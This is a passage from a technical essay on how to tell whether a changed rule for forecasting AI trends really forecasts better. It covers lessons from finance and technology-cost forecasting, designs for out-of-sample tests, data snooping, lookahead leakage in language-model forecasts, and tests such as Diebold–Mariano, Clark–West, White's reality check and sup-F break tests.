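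Variables from later research did only somewhat better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) examined 29 variables from 26 newer papers, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, although the sample included the years used to discover them. Half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample. A table in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov) covers these and the older variables with data to 2020. The historical average beat the rule in 38 of its 54 rows. A few variables held up, notably one based on companies' accounting accruals, which had an out-of-sample R² of 16.7% in one version.

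### Presidential election models

Election forecasters have about as few data points as AI forecasters. A typical US model uses a few variables, such as economic growth and the president's approval rating, to predict the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote. Fewer than 20 post-war elections are available to fit it.

Before the 2000 US presidential election, seven election-forecasting models gave Al Gore between about 53% and 60% of the two-party vote. He won 50.3%. The forecasts were too high by about 2.5 to 10 points, although models of this kind often fitted past elections to within about two points.

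Alan Abramowitz's "time for change" model forecasts US presidential elections from the president's approval, economic growth and whether the president's party has held the White House for just one term. In 2012 Abramowitz added a term for political polarisation, arguing that elections since 1996 had been closer than the model implied. He had only four elections to base it on. The new term lowered the forecast of Barack Obama's vote share to 50.6%, and Obama won 52.0%. The correction was therefore at least too large, and may have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. But a miss of 1.4 points is ordinary for these models, and one election is far too little evidence to show whether the change was a good idea.

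### Adjusted rules that passed their tests

A rule can stay accurate on new data even after heavy adjustment. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) describes a system of 99 rules for forecasting annual economic and demographic series. The system combined four standard ways of extending a trend and changed their weights according to features of the series, such as a recent jump or an unstable trend. Collopy and Armstrong tuned it on 36 series over hundreds of runs, adding and removing rules to see how accuracy changed.

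They then tested it on 18 series that they had not used for tuning. They added those to the tuning set, revised the rules and tested the revised system on 36 more, then repeated this with a final 36. The baseline was a plain average of several standard methods, which is hard to beat. Across the three tests, the system's median percentage error was 13% lower than the baseline's one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead.

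The gains depended on the series, and the system did slightly worse than the plain average on series with two or more signs of instability. All the series came from one well-known forecasting competition, and Collopy and Armstrong acknowledge that their rules may suit only that collection. One of their results bears directly on AI trend lines. Forecasts were more accurate when they used judgement to choose between exponential and linear growth than when they picked whichever form fitted the past better.

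In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues backtested six rules for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies, making forecasts from many different past years. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially.

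J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond went further in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using past misses to work out how wide an error band should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade. Suppose a forecaster estimates the yearly change from the last m changes and projects it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent with variance K², the forecast error has variance

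K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. With five past changes, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead and 30K² ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large.

Farmer and Lafond compared the forecast errors implied by a simple formula with the errors in backtests on 53 technologies. The actual errors were larger, so they allowed each shock to be correlated with the next, which widened the range of expected errors. The errors of very different technologies then followed roughly the same distribution. This is good evidence that a forecaster can estimate the reliability of a simple trend, although Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation partly to match the backtest errors. They also left out technologies whose costs had shown no clear improvement, and a forecaster can't always know in advance which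 those will be.

### Forecasts that growth would level off

Forecasters often assume a steep trend will slow because it cannot continue forever. Like any other change to the rule, this can make the forecast worse, even though it feels cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling.

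It is slightly unfair to judge the energy projections as predictions, since the agency presents them as scenarios based on government policies. The examples are also a selection of failures, so they can't show how often forecasts of a slowdown are wrong. The same essay mentions the airspeed record, which did stop rising, at around 3,500 km/h. The solar and birth-rate cases do show that a forecaster can be right that a trend must end and still lose accuracy for years by predicting the end too early. People have made similar forecasts about AI.

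For trends whose causes nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming that they will continue for about as long as they have already lasted. A trend that has run for seven years would then have a 22% chance of ending within the next two. This rule is specific enough to backtest, but the essay doesn't test it, and its author admits being unsure what the assumed distribution means for AI.

### What carries over to AI

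The percentages from finance do not carry over directly to AI trends. Investors cannot remove the growth in time horizons by trading on it, so the extra fall after publication has no clear counterpart. Stock returns are also much noisier than the long-run growth in AI ability, so the finance results are more relevant to a claimed change in that growth than to the growth itself.

For example, suppose a forecaster shortens a doubling time from seven months to four after seeing new models. That raises growth from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. If 26% of that increase weren't real, as in the gap before publication that McLean and Pontiff studied, the true doubling time would be 4.5 months. If 73% weren't, as with the banks' strategies, it would be 5.8 months. The finance studies don't show which figure is closer for AI, or whether either is close.

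The warning signs from other fields are more likely to apply to AI trends than the percentages are. Rules with more parts lost more accuracy, and so did rules that depended on a few observations. Someone forecasting AI trends can check for that dependence by refitting the trend without its newest or most influential model. If a claimed speed-up mostly disappears, it deserves little confidence.

Copying the successful tests is harder in AI. Collopy and Armstrong had 90 series for validation, and Farmer and Lafond could pool forecast errors from 53 technologies, but AI has only a handful of long series, and they overlap. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many of the same models, so a rule that works on both has not passed two independent tests. Forecasters could borrow error bands from other technologies, but those bands describe costs that mostly fell over decades,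 and nobody knows whether AI's much faster growth is as regular.

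## What counts as an out-of-sample test?

Few long AI series are available, so forecasters usually have to test a changed rule by splitting a series they already have. They can easily keep the later data out of the fitting by giving the software only the early part. In a true out-of-sample test, the later data must also have no influence on the choice of rule, which is much harder to ensure because the forecaster has usually seen the whole chart.

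### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest design is a random holdout. The forecaster sets aside, say, a fifth of the AI models at random, fits the rule to the rest and scores it on the ones set aside. This works well for data with no time order. But in a trend, most of the models set aside were released between models used in the fit, so the rule only has to fill gaps. A rule that joined each point to the next would do well, even though it makes no forecast. In the earlier example of 15 models, the quadratic's expected squared error was 6% higher than the line's at the old dates, but 170% higher a year later. A random holdout would show a difference closer to 6%.

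A single time split is better because it tests extrapolation. The forecaster picks a date, fits the rule to the models released before it and forecasts the later ones. The main weakness is that all the forecasts come from one fitted line. If that line is slightly too steep, its forecasts for the later models will all be wrong in the same direction, so five of them provide much less evidence than five independent forecasts.

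In an expanding-window test, the forecaster repeats the exercise from many dates, adding the newest data to the fit each time. Welch and Goyal used this design for stock returns, and Epoch AI has used it to test AI trends. In a rolling-window test, the forecaster also drops the oldest data. Rossi and Inoue (2012) explain in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that a long window gives more precise estimates if the trend is stable, while a short one works better if the trend changes. Either design shows whether a rule's advantage lasted or came from one lucky period.

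A stricter backtest uses only the figures available at each past date. Economists can do this because archives keep the first published version of many statistics. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), for example, takes US inflation and growth figures from an archive kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. AI data also change after publication. METR's January 2026 revision raised the gap between GPT-5 and one version of GPT-4 from about four doublings to nearly six. A backtest that uses the revised figures for 2025 gives the rule a steeper trend than anyone could have seen at the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem.

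The strongest design is a prospective test. The forecaster freezes the rule, publishes it with the scoring method, and waits for new data. Scientists call this kind of advance commitment preregistration. The new data cannot have influenced the rule, because they did not exist when the forecaster chose it. But a year of waiting may produce only a handful of useful data points, and the forecaster can still spoil the test by redefining the target or the standard of success after seeing the result.

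### A break date that passes its own test

A forecaster can run an expanding-window test correctly and still get a worthless result. Suppose an AI time horizon either doubles or stays the same each quarter, depending on a fair coin flip. Its average growth rate is constant, at one doubling every six months. Over twelve quarters, the horizon happens to double in quarters 3, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12.

A forecaster sees on the chart one doubling in the first six quarters and five in the last six. The baseline rule forecasts that growth next quarter will equal the average since the start. The forecaster changes the rule to use the average since quarter 7, when progress seems to have sped up. To check the change, the forecaster runs an expanding-window test on quarters 8 to 12, in which both rules use only the growth in earlier quarters.

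| Quarter | Actual doublings | Baseline forecast | Forecast with break at quarter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The changed rule has a 31% lower error. But the forecaster put the break at quarter 7 because growth was fast in the quarters that followed, and the test uses those same quarters. Someone forecasting at the end of quarter 7 would have seen only one doubling and had no reason to propose a break.

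The changed rule does worse than the baseline on new coin flips. It forecasts 0.83 doublings per quarter, which gives an expected squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. Over the next year, it predicts tenfold growth instead of the baseline's fourfold.

A partial remedy is to have the software search for the break again in each window. Before each forecast, it tries every date with at least two quarters on either side and picks the one that best fits the growth so far. This gives an error of 0.31 and cuts the lead over the baseline from 31% to 10%. The remaining lead is still luck, because the forecaster decided to search for breaks only after seeing a chart that seemed to contain one.

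### Ideas that come from the test period

In *Robust monitoring machine*, Yae and Luo (2023) call this problem out-of-sample R² hacking, after the score that Welch and Goyal used to compare stock-market forecasts with the historical average. As with Gelman and Loken's forking paths, it can happen even if the researcher tests only one rule. For example, researchers in the 1990s found that stock returns were easier to predict in recessions. Others then built rules that exploited this pattern and backtested them on past decades. A forecaster in those decades would have had little reason to choose such a rule.

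Someone forecasting AI trends could make the same mistake with a plausible causal story. They might propose that growth speeds up whenever companies adopt a major new training method, and backtest the rule over a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The rule might be right, but if they got the idea from the growth that followed those models, a successful backtest adds almost nothing to the evidence that suggested it.

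Yae and Luo try to solve the problem by taking choices away from the researcher. Their system switches between a proposed stock-market forecast and the historical average, using only the record of how well each has done. The software turns this record into hundreds of statistical features, and three standard machine-learning methods, combined with equal weights, choose the forecast. The system picked the proposed forecast 57.0% of the time when that was better, and the historical average 56.8% of the time when that was better. Both figures are modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

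This approach removes only some of the hindsight. The proposed forecast came from a 2010 paper, so a backtest over years before 2010 still uses an idea published later. The approach would also be hard to apply to AI, where a series of 15 models has too few data points to choose reliably among hundreds of features.

### Choosing the split or the window afterwards

A forecaster who tries several ways of splitting the data can pick the one that favours the new rule. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much this raises the false-positive rate for a rule with one worthless extra parameter, using a test that should wrongly favour the rule 5% of the time. If a researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and reports the best result, the rate rises to 15%. Trying only the splits between 80%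 and 90% raises it above 10%.

False positives are most common when the split is late and leaves only a short test period, and real improvements are easiest to detect when it is early. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who are often most interested in the newest models. Testing a rule on the last three of 15 models puts the split at 80%, at the edge of the range where a search is most likely to find a false positive.

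Hansen and Timmermann show the effect on real data with a rule that forecasts US stock returns from the default spread, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. Their data ran from 1926 to 2010, and they tried test periods starting from 1934 to 2002. The rule seemed to beat the historical average only if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. The lowest p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the rule were worthless, was 3.4%. Correcting for the choice of split raised it above 10%. A rule based on dividends passed even with the correction.

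The length of the window gives a forecaster similar freedom. Rossi and Inoue note that studies of exchange rates have used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. They simulated 200 observations in which the new rule had no real advantage, and let a researcher report the best result from any window between 30 and 170 observations long. The false-positive rate rose from about 5% to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the type of test. Even with only five windows to choose from, it was above 13%.

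Fixing one window in advance can also mislead. Rossi and Inoue found that a test with a single arbitrary window could easily miss a real improvement if the relationship changed partway through the data. They recommend running the test with many windows, then judging the best or the average result against a threshold that accounts for having tried many windows. An AI forecaster can at least report the results for every reasonable starting date and window, so that readers can see whether the new rule forecasts better in most of them.

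### Testing on the same held-back data again and again

Held-back data also become a weaker test each time a forecaster uses them to revise the rule. Suppose a forecaster fits a rule to models released before 2025, tests it on later ones and finds that it forecasts too little growth. The forecaster makes the rule steeper and tests it again. After a few rounds of this, the slope is close to the one that best fits the later models. The forecaster has fitted the rule to those models by hand, even though the software never used them for fitting.

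*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents a way to limit overfitting to held-back data. The analyst cannot look at the held-back data directly and has to submit each question to a program. If the results on the training data and the held-back data roughly match, the program returns only the training result. If they differ, it returns the held-back result with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the held-back data except when a finding fails to carry over. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) describes how the researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated case in which an analyst would otherwise have overfitted the held-back data.

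The method needs a large dataset. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that n data points can support grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes every question in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to n, or to n² with the reusable holdout. These growth rates offer little reassurance when n is 5 or 15. With so few models, noise large enough to hide the details of the held-back data would also hide the difference between two forecasting rules.

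Forecasters can also weaken a test by reusing the same data across a field. If twenty forecasters test their rules on the same METR models from 2025, and each reads what worked for the others before proposing a new rule, those models gradually stop being out-of-sample for any of them.

### Language models that remember the test period

Some forecasters now ask language models to make forecasts, and measure the models' accuracy by asking about past dates. A model may have learned the outcome in training, so researchers often tell it to ignore everything after a certain date.

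Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a given date works. In one prompt, they gave a model the US interest rate, inflation and growth figures for May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt gave the same figures and cutoff but presented the figures as the latest data in February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases. They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, collecting 100 forecasts from each prompt.

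All three models tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With the figures for November 2008, for instance, the models usually forecast a recession when given the real date, but put more emphasis on inflation when given a date in 2030.

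The models' explanations often gave no sign of the leak. DeepSeek-V3.1 offered sensible economic arguments for its gloomy 2008 forecasts, and only the comparison with the 2030 version made those forecasts look suspicious. Occasionally the leak was obvious, as when Qwen3 Instruct, in a forecast dated August 2008, cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model might fail the test because it responds to the date itself, even if it used no later knowledge. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, changed with the month in the prompt. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated that part of the test with matching months and still found large gaps. They also compared forecasts for different future dates, whose outcomes the models could not have seen, and most of the differences were much smaller. Later knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the failures.

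A model could do too well in a backtest even if it ignored the outcomes, because it may know a great deal about the policies and debates of 2005 but will know much less about the months after its own release. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. They tried to detect it with a second test that set the cutoff to the forecast date. All three models failed this test too, though it cannot separate context bias from knowledge of the outcome.

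Only test periods after a language model's release are clearly safe, and they contain few data. Switching to a newer model makes the problem worse, since its training data cover more of the past. Later results can also leak in when a forecaster asks a language model to choose between a line and a curve "as of January 2024". The forecaster may have avoided looking at those results, but the model's training data probably include them.

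### The case against simulated out-of-sample tests

Some econometricians think researchers rely too much on backtests. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) argues that when a relationship appears in the full dataset but fails out-of-sample, the out-of-sample test may have had too little data to detect it. The paper therefore challenges the common view that such a relationship is probably spurious.

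They point out that a proper in-sample test already allows for the better fit that an extra parameter brings. If the researcher chose the rule in advance, the test will wrongly favour it only 5% of the time, the same as a proper out-of-sample test. If the researcher tried many rules, both tests can give misleading results. They argue that a backtest protects against mining no better than an in-sample test does, because a researcher can see the backtest's result and try something else before publishing.

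Inoue and Kilian used simulations to compare how well the tests detect real relationships, splitting the data at points between 30% and 70% of the way through. For a single rule chosen in advance, the in-sample test was more likely to detect the relationship in every case. When they allowed for a search over two candidate variables and corrected the thresholds, the in-sample test still did better if theory predicted the direction of the effect. Otherwise, the expanding-window test sometimes did better.

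Diebold and Roberto Mariano designed a test to compare forecasts, such as those from two professional forecasters. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) complains that researchers mostly use it to compare models through simulated forecasts, although simpler and more convincing tests on the full dataset exist for that purpose.

A mathematical result supports part of this complaint. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2013) shows that a common out-of-sample test is equivalent to the difference between two standard in-sample statistics, one for the full dataset and one for the part before the split. Diebold concludes that the test subtracts useful evidence without any benefit, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann studied.

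The loss would be serious for AI trends. With 15 evenly spaced models, a forecaster who fits a line to only the first ten gets a standard error for the slope that is 1.8 times as large as with all 15, and one who fits a quadratic gets a standard error for the bend that is 2.8 times as large. A curve that would forecast better from now on could therefore fail a backtest because the early models contained too little information about the bend. Diebold (2017) discusses later work that measures this inefficiency and finds that bagging, which averages forecasts over many resampled versions of the data, can greatly reduce it.

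Inoue and Kilian go too far, however, in treating the two kinds of test as equally vulnerable to mining. Diebold himself grants that mining may be harder with simulated out-of-sample tests, and Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, show how much harder it can be. They simulated 50 observations with a set of worthless predictors and looked for a rule that beat the true one by a margin that would normally count as significant. With 25 predictors to choose from, the best rule did so in-sample more than 70% of the time. On new data, a search through 4,845 combinations of four predictors had only a 5% chance of finding such a rule, because errors in estimating extra parameters make its forecasts worse.

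This protection is much weaker for simple rules. By the same formula, if each candidate adds only one parameter, searching eight independent candidates is enough to create a 5% chance of a false winner. Many changes to AI trend rules add only one or two parameters. The simulation also used predictors chosen without looking at the test data, so it doesn't show that the protection holds for a break date the forecaster picked from the test period.

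Part of the disagreement is about what the test is for. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a relationship exists, which they accept is a different question from which rule forecasts best. For example, a bend in a trend can be real but too slight to improve the forecasts. An in-sample test on all the data is usually better for finding out whether there is a bend, provided it corrects for the search. A backtest is more useful for measuring how far off a rule's year-ahead forecasts would have been, including the effect of badly estimated parameters. It can also show that a rule worked in some periods and failed in others.

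Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both out-of-sample and full-sample results. They suggest being suspicious of a rule that does well out of sample but fits the full data poorly, because its success is more likely to be luck. But when recent AI models inspired the change to a rule, agreement between the two results is weak evidence, because both depend on the data from those models.

A prospective test avoids most of these objections. The forecaster can fit the frozen rule to every model released so far, without holding any back, and nobody can adjust the rule to results that do not yet exist. The test can still lack power, since a year may bring too few new models to tell two good rules apart.

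## Which statistical tests can show that a changed rule is better?

One rule will nearly always have a lower error than another on new data, even if the two are equally good in the long run. In the coin-flip example, the worthless break at quarter 7 cut the error by 31%. Statistical tests compare a difference like this with what luck alone would produce. The right test depends on how the changed rule was chosen. A rule fixed in advance needs only a simple test, but a rule picked from many candidates, or one with a break date found in the data, has to meet a higher threshold.

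### Two rules fixed in advance

For each forecast, the loss difference is

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

where e₁ₜ is the baseline rule's miss, e₂ₜ is the changed rule's miss, and L is the loss, usually the square of the miss. A positive difference means that the changed rule did better. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference d̄ over n forecasts is further from zero than luck would explain:

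DM = √n × d̄ / ω

Here ω² is the long-run variance of the differences, which allows for correlation between neighbouring ones. If the rules are equally accurate and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the coin-flip example, the five loss differences are 0.51, −0.86, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.26. The changed rule won four times out of five, but it lost the other time by more than it won any of the four. DM is only about 0.5, so luck could easily explain the 31% lead.

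The variance is harder to estimate when forecasts look several periods ahead. Suppose someone forecasts AI time horizons a year ahead, every quarter. If progress jumps unexpectedly in October 2025, the forecasts made in January and April 2025 will both be too low. They look like two failures, but they have the same cause. In general, the errors of good forecasts made h periods ahead can be correlated with those up to h − 1 periods away. The test therefore uses

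ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γⱼ is the covariance between loss differences j periods apart.

The original test finds too many false differences in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and using thresholds from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With eight quarterly forecasts made a year ahead, the multiplier is 0.56 and the 5% threshold is 2.36, so the original statistic would have to reach 4.2.

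Sometimes the test can't be computed because the estimate of ω² is negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts made six periods ahead. The estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Someone who makes monthly AI forecasts six months ahead will have only eight to score after 13 months. Treating a negative estimate as zero, as Diebold and Mariano suggested, automatically makes the difference significant and produces many false positives. For forecasts several periods ahead, the 2017 paper recommends a test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate is always positive.

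### When one rule contains the other

Many changes to AI trend rules add a parameter to the old rule. A straight line, for example, is a quadratic with no bend, so the two rules are nested. If the true trend is straight, noise in the estimated bend should give the quadratic a larger error than the line, as in the example of 15 models. The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the two errors are equal when the extra parameter is worthless, so it is biased against the larger rule.

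Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. If f₁ and f₂ are the two forecasts of the same outcome, then

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(f₁ − f₂) − (f₁ − f₂)²

When the extra parameter is worthless, the baseline's error e₁ is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term can never be positive, and this is what pulls the comparison towards the baseline. Clark and West add it back, giving an adjusted difference for each forecast:

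c = e₁² − [e₂² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

The forecaster averages c over all the forecasts and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.282 is significant at the 10% level, and one above 1.645 at the 5% level. In 48 sets of simulated one-step forecasts where the larger rule was no real improvement, the 10% test typically gave a false positive about 8% of the time. Without the adjustment, the typical rate was below 1%, so the unadjusted test would also miss many real improvements. For forecasts several steps ahead with little data, Clark and West found that a bootstrap, which estimates the threshold by resampling, was clearly more reliable.

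A rule can pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than the baseline. The test adjusts for the noise from estimating the extra parameter, but that noise remains in the rule's actual forecasts. A pass is therefore evidence that the bend is real, but not that the estimated bend improves the forecasts. Reports of a Clark–West result should also include the unadjusted errors.

The test also does nothing about how the forecaster found the extra parameter. In the coin-flip example, the worthless break scores 1.51, enough to pass at the 10% level. (With only five forecasts, the t threshold of 1.53 would be more appropriate, and the break would narrowly fail.)

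Two rules can coincide when the trend is simple enough, even if neither is a special case of the other. For example, a curve that levels off and a curve that steepens can both reduce to the same exponential. The loss differences and their variance are then close to zero, which makes the usual Diebold–Mariano statistic unreliable. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a random perturbation to the statistic's numerator and denominator, so the forecaster doesn't need to find out first whether the rules overlap.

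### The best of many rules

If a forecaster tries many rules and tests only the winner, the usual thresholds are too low, because the best of K worthless rules is expected to look good. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, estimates how good the winner would look by luck. The procedure is as follows:

1. Average each changed rule's loss differences against the baseline, and note the largest average.
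2. Draw a new set of forecast dates at random from the real ones, with replacement. Draw them in runs of neighbouring dates, to preserve correlation over time, and use the same dates for every rule.
3. Recalculate each rule's average on the drawn dates, then subtract its actual average. This imitates a world in which no rule beats the baseline.
4. Record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 some 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of recorded results that are larger than the actual winner's average.

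Using the same dates for every rule preserves the correlation between close variants, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess it.

White applied the method to daily forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from June 1991 to May 1994. It compared 3,654 models, each using three of 29 indicators popular with traders, against a baseline that predicted the average past return. The best model's typical error was 0.6% lower than the baseline's. When tested as if it were the only candidate, the best model had a p-value of 10.7%, which some researchers would call borderline. The reality check raised the p-value to 36.7%.

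A second researcher can continue the search without seeing the rules that the first one tried. They need the data, the baseline, the best score so far, the list of recorded maxima and the settings that generated the random dates. AI forecasters who test their rules on the same few models could keep a shared record of this kind, though it would leave out any rules that nobody wrote down.

The reality check can miss real improvements if the list includes bad rules. Step 3 shifts every rule's average to zero, even if the rule did much worse than the baseline. A hundred bad rules therefore add a hundred chances of a lucky maximum and raise the threshold. The method also compares raw averages, so a single rule with very erratic errors, such as a steep curve extended too far, can produce most of the maxima.

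Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, advises against using the original reality check for these reasons. Hansen's alternative, which became the test of superior predictive ability, follows the same steps with two changes. It divides each average by its standard error, so that erratic rules don't dominate, and it leaves clearly bad rules at their poor averages instead of raising them to zero. A rule usually counts as clearly bad if its average is more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the baseline, where n is the number of forecasts. For 15 forecasts, the cutoff is about 1.4 standard errors.

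A forecaster with several rules and no natural baseline can use the model confidence set, which *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) compares to a confidence interval. The forecaster starts with all the candidate rules and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the forecaster drops the worst rule and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. The remaining set should contain the best rule with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Less informative data leave more rules in the set, so with only a handful of new AI models, most reasonable rules will probably survive. If the old rule is among them, the data haven't shown that the change was an improvement.

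### Two corrections from finance

Investors use two other methods to judge a strategy picked from many backtests. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) shows how such methods can apply to forecasts, by treating each loss difference as the return from switching to the new rule. The Sharpe ratio of these returns is their average divided by their standard deviation. If the errors are uncorrelated over time, this ratio is proportional to the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

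The deflated Sharpe ratio, devised by David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, is the probability that a rule's true ratio exceeds what the search would produce by luck:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)]

Φ converts a normal score into a probability, S is the winning rule's ratio, and S₀ is the ratio expected from the best of K worthless rules. g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are (0 for a normal distribution), and g₄ measures how often they take extreme values (3 for a normal distribution).

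Suppose a changed rule has a ratio of 0.5 over 16 independent forecasts with normally distributed loss differences. If it was the only rule tried, S₀ is zero and the formula gives a probability of 97%. If it was the best of eight independent rules, S₀ is about 0.36 and the probability falls to 70%.

The correction requires a known number of independent rules, and loss differences that are independent and behave the same way throughout the period. AI forecasts rarely meet these conditions, as Saks acknowledged when using the ratio to widen their error bands. Squared errors are also far from normally distributed, and 16 of them are too few to estimate g₃ and g₄ well.

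The probability of backtest overfitting measures the whole search, not just the winner. The forecaster records every rule's losses over time and cuts the record into an even number of blocks, say eight. For each of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight blocks, the forecaster finds the rule that did best on those four and checks how it ranked on the other four. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranked below the median. Among equally worthless rules it should be about 50%, because a rule's performance in one half doesn't predict its performance in the other. Saks reports figures near 90% for several early trading strategies, meaning that the rule that won on one half usually did worse than most of the alternatives on the other.

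This method avoids relying on a single split, but it ignores chronological order. In many of the 70 splits, the forecaster chooses the rule on later blocks and tests it on earlier ones. That is reasonable if all periods are alike, but if AI progress sped up, a rule that suits recent data would fail on older blocks and look overfitted. The method also needs the losses of every rule tried, including the discarded ones.

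### Break dates found in the data

Anyone who searches for the date at which growth changed is also comparing many rules, one for each possible date. For a single date, the standard test compares the sum of squared misses without a break, RSS₀, with the sum when the parameters can differ on either side, RSS₁:

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − p)]

where q is the number of parameters that can change and p is the total number in the rule with the break.

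In the coin-flip example, a break at quarter 7 reduces the sum of squares from 3 to 1.67, which gives F = 8.0. If the forecaster had named quarter 7 in advance, the p-value from ordinary tables would be 1.8%. But quarter 7 has the largest F of any date. Twelve coin flips have 4,096 equally likely sequences, and searching every date with at least two quarters on either side finds a break at least this strong in 508 of them, so the real p-value is about 12%.

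The sup-F test, whose theory Donald Andrews worked out in 1993, makes the same correction for large samples. The forecaster calculates F for every date in the middle of the series, usually the central 70%, and compares the largest value with thresholds calculated for a maximum. If one parameter can change, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. Using the lower threshold after a search would detect a break that isn't there roughly 30% of the time. A longer series has more dates to search, but White points out that the test gets better at detecting a real break as the data grow.

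The standard sup-F tables assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, so they don't suit a test for a change in the slope of an AI trend line, where the explanatory variable is time. A forecaster can instead simulate the threshold by generating several thousand series from an unbroken line, with the real release dates and realistic noise, and searching each one for its best break. The threshold is the value of F that the best break exceeds in only 5% of the series.

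Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. It then tests whether one break is better than none, whether a second improves on the first, and so on, with a higher threshold at each stage. It also gives confidence intervals for the dates. But each segment needs enough data to estimate its own trend. An AI series of 15 models with two breaks has an average of only five points per segment, so the procedure isn't very informative for a series that short.

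Passing this test, like passing the Clark–West test, doesn't show that the new slope forecasts better. The thresholds also don't account for a forecaster who tried a curve or several benchmarks before settling on a break.

### Rules that give probabilities

Some rules forecast a range or a full probability distribution. Squared error measures only how far the central forecast was from the outcome, so it can't reward a forecaster for judging uncertainty well. A proper score can, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

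The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose two rules make the same central forecast with normal error bands, but one has a standard deviation of half a doubling and the other has one of a full doubling. If the outcome is a quarter of a doubling from the central forecast, the narrow band scores 0.35 and the wide one 0.95. If it is one and a half doublings away, the narrow band scores 4.7 and the wide one 2.0. A single large miss can therefore cancel the gains from several good forecasts.

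The continuous ranked probability score penalizes large misses less. It measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and the outcome, and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. Goulet Coulombe notes that either score can replace squared error in the loss difference, so forecasters can compare two probabilistic rules with the same kind of test.

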